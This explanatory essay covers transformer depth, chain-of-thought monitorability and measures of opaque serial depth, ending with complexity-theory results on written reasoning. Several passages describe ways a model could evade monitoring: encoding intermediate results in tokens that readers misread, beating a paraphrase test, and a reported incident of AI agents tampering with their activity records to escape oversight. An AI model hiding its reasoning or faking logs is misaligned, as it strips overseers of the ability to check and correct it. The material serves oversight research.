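# Internal Depth and Written Reasoning in Language Models: Which Is Easier to Interpret?

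## Two places where a language model can compute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, nearly all of which use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. When a model works on a multi-step problem, it can keep its intermediate results in two places. It can hold them inside the network, as long lists of numbers that pass from one stage of processing to the next. It can also write them out in words before its answer and read them back as input. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning.

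A model that does more of its computation in writing and less inside the network may be easier to understand, because anyone can read the words, while interpreting the network's numbers takes special tools. This advantage is uncertain, since written reasoning can skip steps and researchers already have some tools for interpreting the numbers. Comparing the two starts with how a transformer moves information.

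### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers one after another, with the input by convention at the bottom and the output at the top. Google's Gemma 3 models have between 26 and 62 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026) puts current frontier models at around 100.

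Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for one word can take in information from the vector for another. A feedforward network then works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. At any layer, it is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

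The top of the network turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities (sampling) and appends it to the text. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and in a standard model it produces one token. The next pass starts at the bottom again with the longer text.

A toy problem shows what this means for reasoning. Each of 100 numbered lockers holds a slip of paper with the number of another locker. The prompt lists the number on every slip and asks which locker you reach if you start at locker 41 and follow the slips twelve times. The computation is serial because each lookup needs the result of the one before. Suppose that a lookup takes four layers, a locker number is a single token, and neither model below has a shortcut for doing several lookups at once. (The figures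 are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) A deep model with 48 layers can then follow the whole chain in one pass. A shallow model with 12 layers can do only three lookups per pass, so it has to write down three intermediate results before it can answer.

| Model | Pass | Lookups inside the layers | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1 | 41 → 7 → 63 → 18 → 90 → 22 → 5 → 71 → 36 → 84 → 12 → 59 → 27 | 27 |
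| Shallow | 1 | 41 → 7 → 63 → 18 | 18 |
| Shallow | 2 | 18 → 90 → 22 → 5 | 5 |
| Shallow | 3 | 5 → 71 → 36 → 84 | 84 |
| Shallow | 4 | 84 → 12 → 59 → 27 | 27 |

### Why a late result has to go through the text

The shallow model has to write something down because it reaches locker 18 at its top layer, and the fourth lookup needs that number near the bottom of the stack, where a lookup begins. Inside the network, information cannot pass from a higher layer to a lower one. Attention lets a layer use only what lower layers produced, at the same position or at earlier ones. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that when a model processes a new word, it has already computed high-level representations of all the previous words, but its lower layers cannot use them. Information therefore travels up through the layers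 and forward through the text. Each step goes up at least one layer, so a chain of steps inside the network can be no longer than the number of layers, however long the text is.

Information from the top layer can return to the lower layers only through the token the model writes. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate how little information a token can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. A locker number between 0 and 99 needs fewer than 7 bits, so it fits, but most of the information in the top-layer vector does not.

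The software that runs these models keeps vectors from earlier passes in a key-value cache. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cache is not a second channel alongside the tokens, because the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens alone. The cache saves time, but it doesn't help with depth. If the shallow model has finished its first lookup at layer 4, the next position can use the result from layer 5 onward. That leaves eight layers for the two remaining lookups, the same as before.

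Designers accepted this restriction for the sake of training. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) explains that a network without downward connections can process every position in a training text at once, because the whole text already exists, and that this made very large models practical. The restriction becomes a disadvantage when the model has to produce new text one token at a time.

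The restriction also shows up in experiments. Tirosh and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to track five objects through a series of shuffles and give the final order in one pass. The models handled up to six shuffles but did no better than guessing at twelve or more, even after eight times as much training. A network of the same depth that fed its output at each position into its first layer at the next position solved every length it had trained on, up to sixteen. Tirosh and colleagues also cite Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that when a question needs two facts in sequence, such as where a book's author was born, models sometimes work out the first fact in too late a layer to look up the second. Copying the late result back to an earlier layer repaired up to 66% of those failures.

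### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on this feature of the architecture in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with some forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. They argue that hard tasks require long serial reasoning, which requires somewhere to store intermediate results. In a transformer, a chain of steps too long for the layers has to pass through the text at some point. For a sufficiently hard task, the text therefore contains information that the model uses. If the most dangerous things an AI system could do are also hard in this sense, someone who reads the text has a chance to catch them.

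Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, which is a model's habit of writing out its steps even when it could finish the task without them. Only the shallow model needs to write anything about the lockers. The deep model might still write 18, 5 and 84 before answering, perhaps because it learned from human text that people show their working. A reader could not tell from the two identical pages which model had depended on the numbers. The difference matters if something later discourages writing. For example, a training penalty on long answers could make the deep model drop its working and still get the answer right, whereas the shallow model would start to fail. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that, in the cases where reading the chain of thought has exposed misbehaviour, they do not know how much was due to necessity and how much to propensity.

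Their argument combines a claim about architecture with an observation about current models, and the first is much stronger. A standard transformer is built so that some information must pass through the tokens. (Some newer designs differ. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it produces a token, and Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's Astra model as reportedly using this method.) People can understand that information in current models because the models learn from human writing and so tend to use words as humans do. Levy and colleagues show how a model could pass information through the tokens in a form that people would misunderstand, and their example also works for the lockers. The shallow model could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when it reads the number back. It would write 28, 15 and 94 instead of 18, 5 and 84, and its answer would be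 just as good, but a reader who took the numbers literally would be wrong about all three.

Even if a model reports its results honestly, needing to write some of them doesn't mean it will write them all. A model that can do *k* steps per pass needs *n*/*k* passes, rounded up, to complete a chain of *n* steps, and it must write at least that many results, counting the answer. Of the twelve results, the deep model has to write one and the shallow model four, so eight of the shallow model's results stay in its vectors. If locker 22 were off limits, neither page would show that both models passed through it on the fifth lookup. Only a model limited to one lookup per pass would have to write down every result. Korbak and colleagues accept this limitation and note that fewer tasks will force models to write as models become able to do more in their layers.

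Still, the three extra numbers are useful. If both models give the wrong answer, a reader who has the list of slips can use them to narrow down the shallow model's mistake. If it wrote 18, which is right, and then 6, which is wrong, the mistake is in lookups four to six. The deep model's mistake could be in any of the twelve. When the answer is right, the intermediate numbers are some evidence that the model followed the slips instead of, say, reproducing the answer to a similar puzzle in its training data.

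### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who disagree about whether a model is interpretable often mean different things by the term. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) names three of them. Variable transparency is whether one can understand snapshots of the model's state partway through a computation. Algorithmic transparency is whether one can reconstruct the process that led from those snapshots to the output. Monitorability is whether a reader can correctly identify some property of the model's behaviour from its outputs, for instance that it cheated on a test.

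Anyone can read the shallow model's intermediate results, 18, 5 and 84, provided they mean what they seem to mean. The deep model's eleven intermediate results are in vectors, which makes them harder to read, though not necessarily impossible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a simple method called the logit lens, which takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the final step that normally turns the top vector into token probabilities. Applied a quarter of the way up the deep model, the logit lens might produce "18", or it might produce nothing recognisable, since training doesn't require a middle layer to store a number in the form that the output step expects.

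Explaining the mechanism takes more work, because it requires working out how the network finds the slip for locker 41 among a hundred others, which attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) pick it out, and how the result gets to the next lookup. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The written numbers hardly help, because both models do every lookup inside their layers. The shallow model may still have an advantage. It uses the same 12 layers in all four passes, so explaining three lookups would explain much of the other nine. In the deep model, each lookup has its own four layers with their own weights, so the lookups may not all work the same way. However, the shallow model must also keep track of how far along the chain it is, which the deep model doesn't need to do because its layers handle the lookups in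 a fixed order.

A reader can understand every intermediate state of a computation and still not know the mechanism that produced it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a text diffusion model, which revises a whole block of text over repeated passes. If its draft reads "The answer is 8" after one pass and "The answer is 7" after the next, both states are clear, but they don't show why the answer changed. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to ordinary written reasoning. Levy and colleagues hold that the tokens are stored state and should not count as an explanation, since many different computations could have produced the same tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hold that language models imitate human reasoning closely enough that the text often does set out the actual argument.

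Answering questions about what the model did is the most practical of the three aims and in some ways the least demanding, though success depends on the question as well as the model. A company that wants to know whether its model opened locker 22 needs a correct yes or no. It could get that answer without knowing how attention finds a slip. It could also read three accurate numbers and miss the locker because the model opened it between two of them.

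### The comparison

Suppose two models solve the same problems equally well, but one has more layers and short written reasoning, while the other has fewer layers and long written reasoning. For which model can people better explain the mechanism, read the intermediate states, and answer questions about what the model did? The answer may differ across these three tasks.

"Equally well" has to refer to the model together with whatever it writes, since the shallow model could not do the locker problem without its written numbers. Real models that differ only in depth are also hard to find. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and the smallest has 26, but the largest model's vectors are also more than four times as long (5,376 numbers against 1,152), so a difference in how easy the two are to interpret could come from either. The question applies to ordinary models as well as exotic designs.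 The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka observes that making an ordinary model larger can have the same effect as looping its layers, in that the model does more of its work before each token and may need fewer written steps.

The number of layers is a rough measure of depth, because a layer in one network may contain more consecutive operations than a layer in another, and researchers do not agree on what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore propose measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable step such as a written token.

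## Measuring the computation between written tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues base opaque serial depth on a measure from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a calculation needs. They break the network down into elementary operations and count how many have to happen one after another, so the result does not depend on how anyone counts layers.

### The longest path through a circuit

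A circuit, in this theory, is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers travel along wires into gates, and each gate does one simple operation and passes on the result. The wires never form a loop, and the depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would determine how long the calculation takes, no matter how many gates there were. A transformer does a huge amount of work in parallel, but circuit depth counts only the longest chain of steps that have to wait for earlier ones.

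The count depends on what a single gate may do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let a gate combine two numbers by an associative operation (one where the grouping doesn't matter), such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. They also let it apply a function to one number, if the function consists of analytic pieces, which a power series can approximate closely. No gate can add a thousand numbers at once, but a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Adding *n* numbers this way takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up, so a thousand numbers take ten.

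Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The hidden neurons then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
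| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The first layer requires no addition because each neuron has only one input. Each of the two later sums has four terms and takes two rounds. Widening both hidden layers to eight neurons would add one round to each sum, for a total of 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would bring the total to 13, so even in a network this small, an extra layer increases depth more than doubling the width does.

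Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They count only circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of the network's parameters (its learned weights). Without this limit, a giant table with the right output for every possible input would count as a circuit, and it could make a very deep network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible, but any qualifying circuit gives an upper bound on the model's depth. All the published figures for real models are upper bounds of this kind.

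### Marking the readable nodes

A model that writes a thousand tokens runs a thousand forward passes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole run as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each pass and the written tokens as the links between copies. They always mark the prompt and the final output as interpretable nodes, and in an ordinary transformer they also mark every written token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit from one marked node to the next.

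In the locker example, both models go through 48 layers in total. The deep model does so in one unbroken stretch, while the shallow model writes a number after every 12 layers, so its longest opaque stretch is 12 layers. If a reader judged the shallow model's numbers meaningless, they would no longer break up the computation, and its longest opaque stretch would also be 48. For an ordinary transformer, the longest stretch is the pass that produces the last token, since that pass has the most text to attend to. A model can therefore write out reasoning of any length with almost no increase in opaque depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems of this kind, with high serial depth and low opaque serial depth.

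Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no formal definition of an interpretable node, but they suggest two kinds of evidence. For the first, researchers set up cases where they know some fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed its answer, and check whether a reader can recover that fact from the node. The second is how the model was trained. If training pushed a node to imitate human writing, the words there probably mean what they mean to people, unless some other pressure has changed their use. Vectors in the middle of the network fail this second test because nothing pushed them towards language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that written reasoning passes for now, but they warn that reinforcement learning could change this, because it rewards a model for solving the task and so gives the text a second purpose besides resembling human writing.

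They also describe an experiment to check the verdict, in which researchers replace the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase that means the same to a person and see whether the model does worse. If the model relied on some pattern in the wording that people don't notice, the paraphrase would probably destroy the pattern. But the test would not catch a model that added ten to every locker number, because changing "28" to "twenty-eight" preserves the false number.

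### Bounds for real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, using the longest text each model supports. In the formulas, *T* is the number of tokens.

| Model | Layers | Vector length | Bound | Bound at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
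| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text and each have a depth of 181 when the text is 32,768 tokens long. Converting tokens to vectors and vectors to probabilities adds 48, for a total of 4,490. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

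In general, the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer grows as O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)), meaning no faster than a constant times that expression. Here *L* is the number of layers, *T* is the length of the text, and *D* is the length of the vectors, also called the width. Doubling the number of layers about doubles the depth. Doubling the width or the length of the text adds only a few steps to each layer.

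Hand calculation takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that reads a model's code and produces a bound in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it counts some avoidable steps. For instance, it may count adding a constant as a separate step when the circuit could include the constant in a sum it already computes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the program to examine a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many feedforward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model had 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion were active for any one token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower than ordinary "dense" ones.

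The two models differ in several ways that affect the comparison. The test model had 28 layers and a sequence of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and ran at 128,000 tokens. Text length has little effect, since the hand formula for Gemma 3 12B still gives 8,626 with 512 tokens. The number of layers accounts for roughly half of the gap. The rest is a difference per layer (146 steps against 235), which could come from the experts, the test model's narrower vectors or the extra rescaling steps in Gemma 3.

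Engels and colleagues later ran the program on Gemma 4 models, all at 256,000 tokens, and got the opposite order. A mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters scored 21,235, and a dense one with 31 billion scored 13,750. They attribute the difference to code that, for efficiency, groups the tokens by expert and then puts them back in order. This sorting doesn't affect the model's output, but the program counts it. So neither result shows how experts affect depth. In theory, depth grows at the same rate in both designs, and a mixture-of-experts model would be shallower mainly if its developers built fewer layers because of the experts.

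### A stricter rule for what counts as text

Judgments about readability are hard to make before a model exists. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version that a developer can apply to a design and a training plan. They developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and call it NLS depth, for depth between "natural-language-rooted" nodes. To count as natural-language-rooted, a node has to meet these conditions:

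- The model first learned to produce the node's outputs by imitating material that people can understand. This includes code, images and sound as well as prose.
- The node produces only tokens that got their meaning from that training. Vectors, blends of several tokens and newly invented vocabularies do not qualify.
- Developers have not rebuilt or directly trained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as its own internal vectors.

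Training normally adjusts a network by tracing errors backwards through its calculations, a procedure called backpropagation. In current models, this tracing stops at each written token, because picking a token is not a smooth operation. Sheffield and colleagues warn that if a design let the tracing continue through the token into the previous pass, training could change what the token carries in ways that have no human meaning, and the node would no longer count under the conditions above.

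Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which shortens the circuits considerably. A gate may compute any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Much of the saving comes from normalisation, the rescaling of vectors to a standard size. It takes up 82 of the 169 steps in a typical layer in the older count, and Sheffield and colleagues do most of it in parallel with other work. Since the result depends on the counting method, a depth figure is only useful next to others obtained in the same way. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

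For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a text of *S* tokens, they give this approximation, with each logarithm rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

The formula's terms come from the sums inside a layer. Three of these sums run over *d* numbers. A fourth runs over the inside of the feedforward network, which is typically four times as wide, so it takes two more rounds. Attention needs one sum over the text and another over the roughly 128 numbers that each attention head handles, and this second sum takes seven rounds. Everything else takes eight steps, which brings the fixed part of the formula to 2 + 7 + 8 = 17. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

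The table shows the formula's results for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 on a text of 131,072 tokens, and then for other model shapes.

| Model | Layers | Width | Tokens | Steps per layer | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 4,096 | 131,072 | 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 | 2,624 |
| Eight times the text | 32 | 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 48 + 20 + 17 = 85 | 2,720 |
| Twice the layers | 64 | 4,096 | 131,072 | 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 | 5,248 |
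| Half the layers, twice the width | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 | 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 | 1,376 |

The last model has about twice as many parameters as the original, because the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width. Its NLS depth is still only about half as great, because doubling the width adds just four steps to each layer. A developer can therefore keep a capable model's NLS depth low by making the model shallow and wide.

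A wide model still does at least as much hidden work, because it does more arithmetic in each pass than the original, but in fewer consecutive steps. Sheffield and colleagues suggest separately tracking the total computation between readable tokens. They have in mind large groups of AI agents, which could exchange vectors instead of text and so do an enormous amount of hidden work together.

### How fast models are getting deeper

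Sheffield and colleagues estimated NLS depth for a range of open models and found that it has risen slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. A model with 16 times the active parameters tends to be about twice as deep. To project this forward, they use a common training rule that increases data in proportion to parameters. Parameters then grow with the square root of training computation, and depth with its eighth root. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

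No open model that reasons in writing had an NLS depth above 17,000. The depths of closed models are secret, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised to find one more than twice that deep. Developers have obtained longer chains of computation mostly by having models write more, which doesn't increase opaque depth. Designs that loop their layers or reason in vectors could quickly change this, because each loop or vector step adds computation between readable tokens.

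### What a low score does and doesn't rule out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect written reasoning to be easier to interpret when there is less serial depth between tokens. This is a reasonable guess, but neither they nor Sheffield and colleagues test it. Serial depth limits what a model could do between tokens, but the model may use much less of that depth or use it in unexpected ways.

The steps in the count are also much smaller than steps of reasoning. If one locker lookup takes four layers, it uses 328 of the 2,624 steps in the original model above, and the whole pass has room for eight lookups. Training determines how much useful work fits into those steps. For example, some researchers train models to do the work of several written steps in a single pass. More of the reasoning then happens without being written down, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that the model's NLS depth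 stays the same because its layers have not changed.

An informal experiment suggests that models of similar stated depth can differ greatly in how much arithmetic they can do without writing out any steps. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, MBaert (2026) tested OpenAI's models on random chains of assignments such as "b = b - d". The models had to answer with only the final value of one variable. Astra could handle chains about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, and four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, before its success rate fell to half.

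MBaert then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result from statistical regularities without doing every step. Two new versions of the test, one with only swaps and one with addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, ruled out the most obvious shortcuts. All the models did worse on them, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

One explanation is that training taught Astra to use its layers better. Another, raised by MBaert, is that the stated depth may not cover every route through the model. In some looped designs, vectors stored at one token can carry late results back to an early stage of the next token, so a limit on the depth per token would not limit the depth of a whole answer. Pachocki did not specify whether the stated depth was per token or for a whole answer. The formal definitions would include such a route, because they cover every path through the entire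 run, but an outsider can't apply them to a secret design.

Even with full access, the score depends heavily on which nodes someone marks as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 for Google's DiffusionGemma if its intermediate states are opaque and 23,571 if they are readable. They found evidence that people can mostly read those states. Sheffield and colleagues still class the model as deep because it passes along some vectors that never had a clear human meaning.

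Their rule is lenient in the opposite case, when reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish. The tokens still count as readable, so the NLS depth doesn't change. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because nobody can tell before training how garbled the text will become. They considered requiring legible reasoning but worried that developers would respond by training the text to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful to the computation behind it. A low NLS depth therefore shows only that long computations have to pass through tokens. Someone has to examine the finished model to find out whether a person can follow those tokens.

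The measure can also overstate a model's capacity for hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores higher than similar models because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation routines. Each routine adds about 100 consecutive steps, for a total of about 12,200. The routine works on 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not carry out any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the high score a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better one might give less weight to paths with very little computation. Kimi-K3, another open model, also has an unusually high score, but its depth comes from a form of attention that passes information along the text. The researchers find this somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

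### How low is low enough?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. Rauno Arike (2026), in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, quotes Irving as saying that experts on circuit complexity agreed that limiting depth achieves little unless you "bound it very low".

Irving calls a limit somewhere in the hundreds "a fake bound". Arike assumes that he means hundreds of layers, since every current model already exceeds a hundred elementary operations. If so, the objection applies to ordinary frontier models as well as looped designs, because ordinary frontier models have around 100 layers.

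The locker example also shows how a shallow network can get around a depth limit. It originally assumed that neither model could do several lookups at once, but suppose a wide model can look up all 100 lockers in parallel. In the first round, it finds where two slips lead from every locker. In the second, it combines those results to find where four slips lead, and in the third, eight. A model with 12 layers has room for three rounds, so it could follow eight slips in one pass instead of three slips. With 24 layers, it could follow 64. Not every task allows this shortcut, but when one does, a model that trades layers for width can improve its NLS depth and still carry out a longer hidden chain of steps than the score suggests.

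Sheffield and colleagues' case for the measure partly answers Irving, although it is not written as a reply. They argue that the tasks they fear most, such as setting up a copy of the model outside its developer's control or behaving well in training to gain power later, need a lot of serial thought. In their view, a model can weigh many plans in parallel but must eventually develop one of them and revise it step by step. If that is right, a depth limit could force dangerous planning into the text even though it fails to do so for many simpler tasks. This is plausible, but it rests on intuition about what planning involves, and no one has proved how much depth such a plan requires.

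Defenders can also say that the measure is most useful for spotting large changes. A model that took a thousand reasoning steps in vectors would have a thousand times the NLS depth of a single pass, and disputes over gates or normalisation could not obscure a jump that large. Irving himself complains about people who announce that a limit exists without saying how good it is, and a published depth figure would at least give critics something to examine. But the figure would have to cover more than the current setting. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, replied to Pachocki that Astra might have a "dial" for depth that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up.

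None of this supplies a threshold, but Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, has proposed one. Under his proposal, a model reasons primarily in text if it can't perform more than 100,000 serial operations without going through text. Arike reports Roger's estimate that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the limit would allow about 250 such passes in a row without text. The formula for NLS depth gives about 8,000 for GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Roger's limit would therefore be an NLS depth of around two million, more than a hundred times that of any open model that reasons in writing.

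Arike suspects that the danger starts much earlier. He changed his mind after an incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with the records of their own activity. To escape oversight, a model may need only enough hidden reasoning in its layers to fake the record of a program it has run, not enough to work out a whole plan. The faked record could then allow it to reason unmonitored. Arike doubts that twice the depth of GPT-4 is enough to do this reliably, but he thinks ten or twenty times might be.

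## What layers and written steps can each compute

A limit on depth forces a model to write out steps only when a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform. For several kinds of problem, complexity theorists have proved how many written tokens make up for missing layers, and how many extra layers would make those tokens unnecessary. These numbers depend mainly on whether the steps have to happen in order. If they do, each step moved from the layers to the text takes about one token. If the model can rearrange the work to run in parallel, a few dozen layers can replace hundreds of tokens.

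### Four classes of problem

Theorists group problems by the circuits that solve them as the input length *n* grows. They let the number of gates grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Four classes matter most for transformers, and each contains the ones above it.

| Class | What solves the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Does a list contain the number 18? |
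| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s in a list even? |
| NC¹ | Circuits of two-input gates, with depth that grows with log *n* | What order are five objects in after *n* shuffles? |
| P | An ordinary computer, in a number of steps polynomial in *n* | What does a given circuit output? |

AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, because no AC⁰ circuit can tell whether a long list has an even number of 1s. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but no one has proved it.

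Majority gates are more powerful than the gates Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to measure opaque serial depth. Each of their gates combines two numbers, so a longer text adds a few steps to each layer. A majority gate can take input from the whole text at once, so a pass through a fixed number of layers has the same depth however long the text is.

### The limits of a single pass

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, concludes that essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰. These results usually assume a fixed number of layers and about log *n* bits per number in the network, enough to store a position in a text of length *n*. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit when the number of bits is also fixed. Those transformers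 stay inside AC⁰, so they can't tell whether a long enough list of bits has an odd or even number of 1s.

TC⁰ still includes many useful tasks, such as counting and adding. The order of the items doesn't matter in a sum, so a network can process them all at once. But what a shuffle does to an object depends on where the earlier shuffles left it. Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects through shuffles is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed number of layers can track the objects in one pass for sequences of every length. Tirosh and colleagues' two-layer models failed at this task.

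### What written steps add

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, one for each gate. The vector that marks each position in the text also stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the inputs, the feedforward network applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a 0 or a 1. For example, suppose a circuit flips its first input and then applies an AND gate to the result and the second input. Given 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate and 1 for the second. Each token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom one, so the circuit can be much deeper than the network.

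This construction allows different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) used a single set of weights for all lengths in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Their model simulates a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one move of the machine, and attention finds what the machine last wrote at the current place on the tape. They showed that the benefit of written steps depends on how fast the number of tokens grows with the length of the input.

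| Written steps | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, such as tracking shuffles, and at most what a computer can do in roughly *n*² steps |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P |

For the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal proved a slightly looser limit, which Li and colleagues tightened. The proof shows how a network could reach the answer without writing a short chain of thought. In the locker example, the shallow model writes three numbers from 0 to 99 before its answer, so there are a million possible pages. A network with enough parallel capacity could check every page at once. For the page "18, 5, 84", it would check that three lookups lead from 41 to 18, three more from 18 to 5, and three more from 5 to 84. It can run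 these checks simultaneously because each starting number is already given. Only one page passes every check, and the network reads the answer from that page.

When the number of tokens in a chain of thought grows only with log *n*, the number of possible chains grows as a polynomial in *n*, which the definition of TC⁰ allows. In theory, a fixed number of layers with enough parallel hardware could therefore do the same computation by handling every possible chain at once, though a network with a million parallel branches is not a practical design.

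*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that transformers can solve more problems with longer chains. For any budget of at least *n* written steps, a budget that grows slightly faster is enough to solve more. For instance, transformers can solve a problem with about *n*^1.01 steps that they can't solve with about *n*.

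Earlier simulations between transformers and Turing machines were inefficient, so combining them proved only that *t*⁹ written steps can solve more problems than *t* steps. Le and colleagues showed that a smaller increase also helps. They padded the input with dummy symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input length. This let them show that if a small increase from one number of steps didn't help, a further increase wouldn't either. Repeating the argument would make *t*⁹ steps no better than *t*, which contradicts the earlier result. The theorem holds for every fixed number of layers, so at any fixed depth some problems still need more written steps. It doesn't identify any practical problem that does.

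### Following 64 links

Pointer chasing, a standard test of serial work in computer science, means following a given number of links through a table, as in the locker example. Suppose the task is now to follow 64 slips among the 100 lockers, and one lookup still takes four layers.

| Method | Layers | Tokens, counting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One slip per pass | 4 | 64 |
| Three slips per pass | 12 | 22 |
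| Twelve slips per pass | 48 | 6 |
| All 64 in one pass, in order | 256 | 1 |
| Eight slips per pass, by doubling | 12 | 8 |
| All 64 in one pass, by doubling | 24 | 1 |

In the first four rows, the model does one lookup after another. Multiplying layers by tokens gives between 256 and 288 each time, so a model with a third of the layers needs about three times as many tokens.

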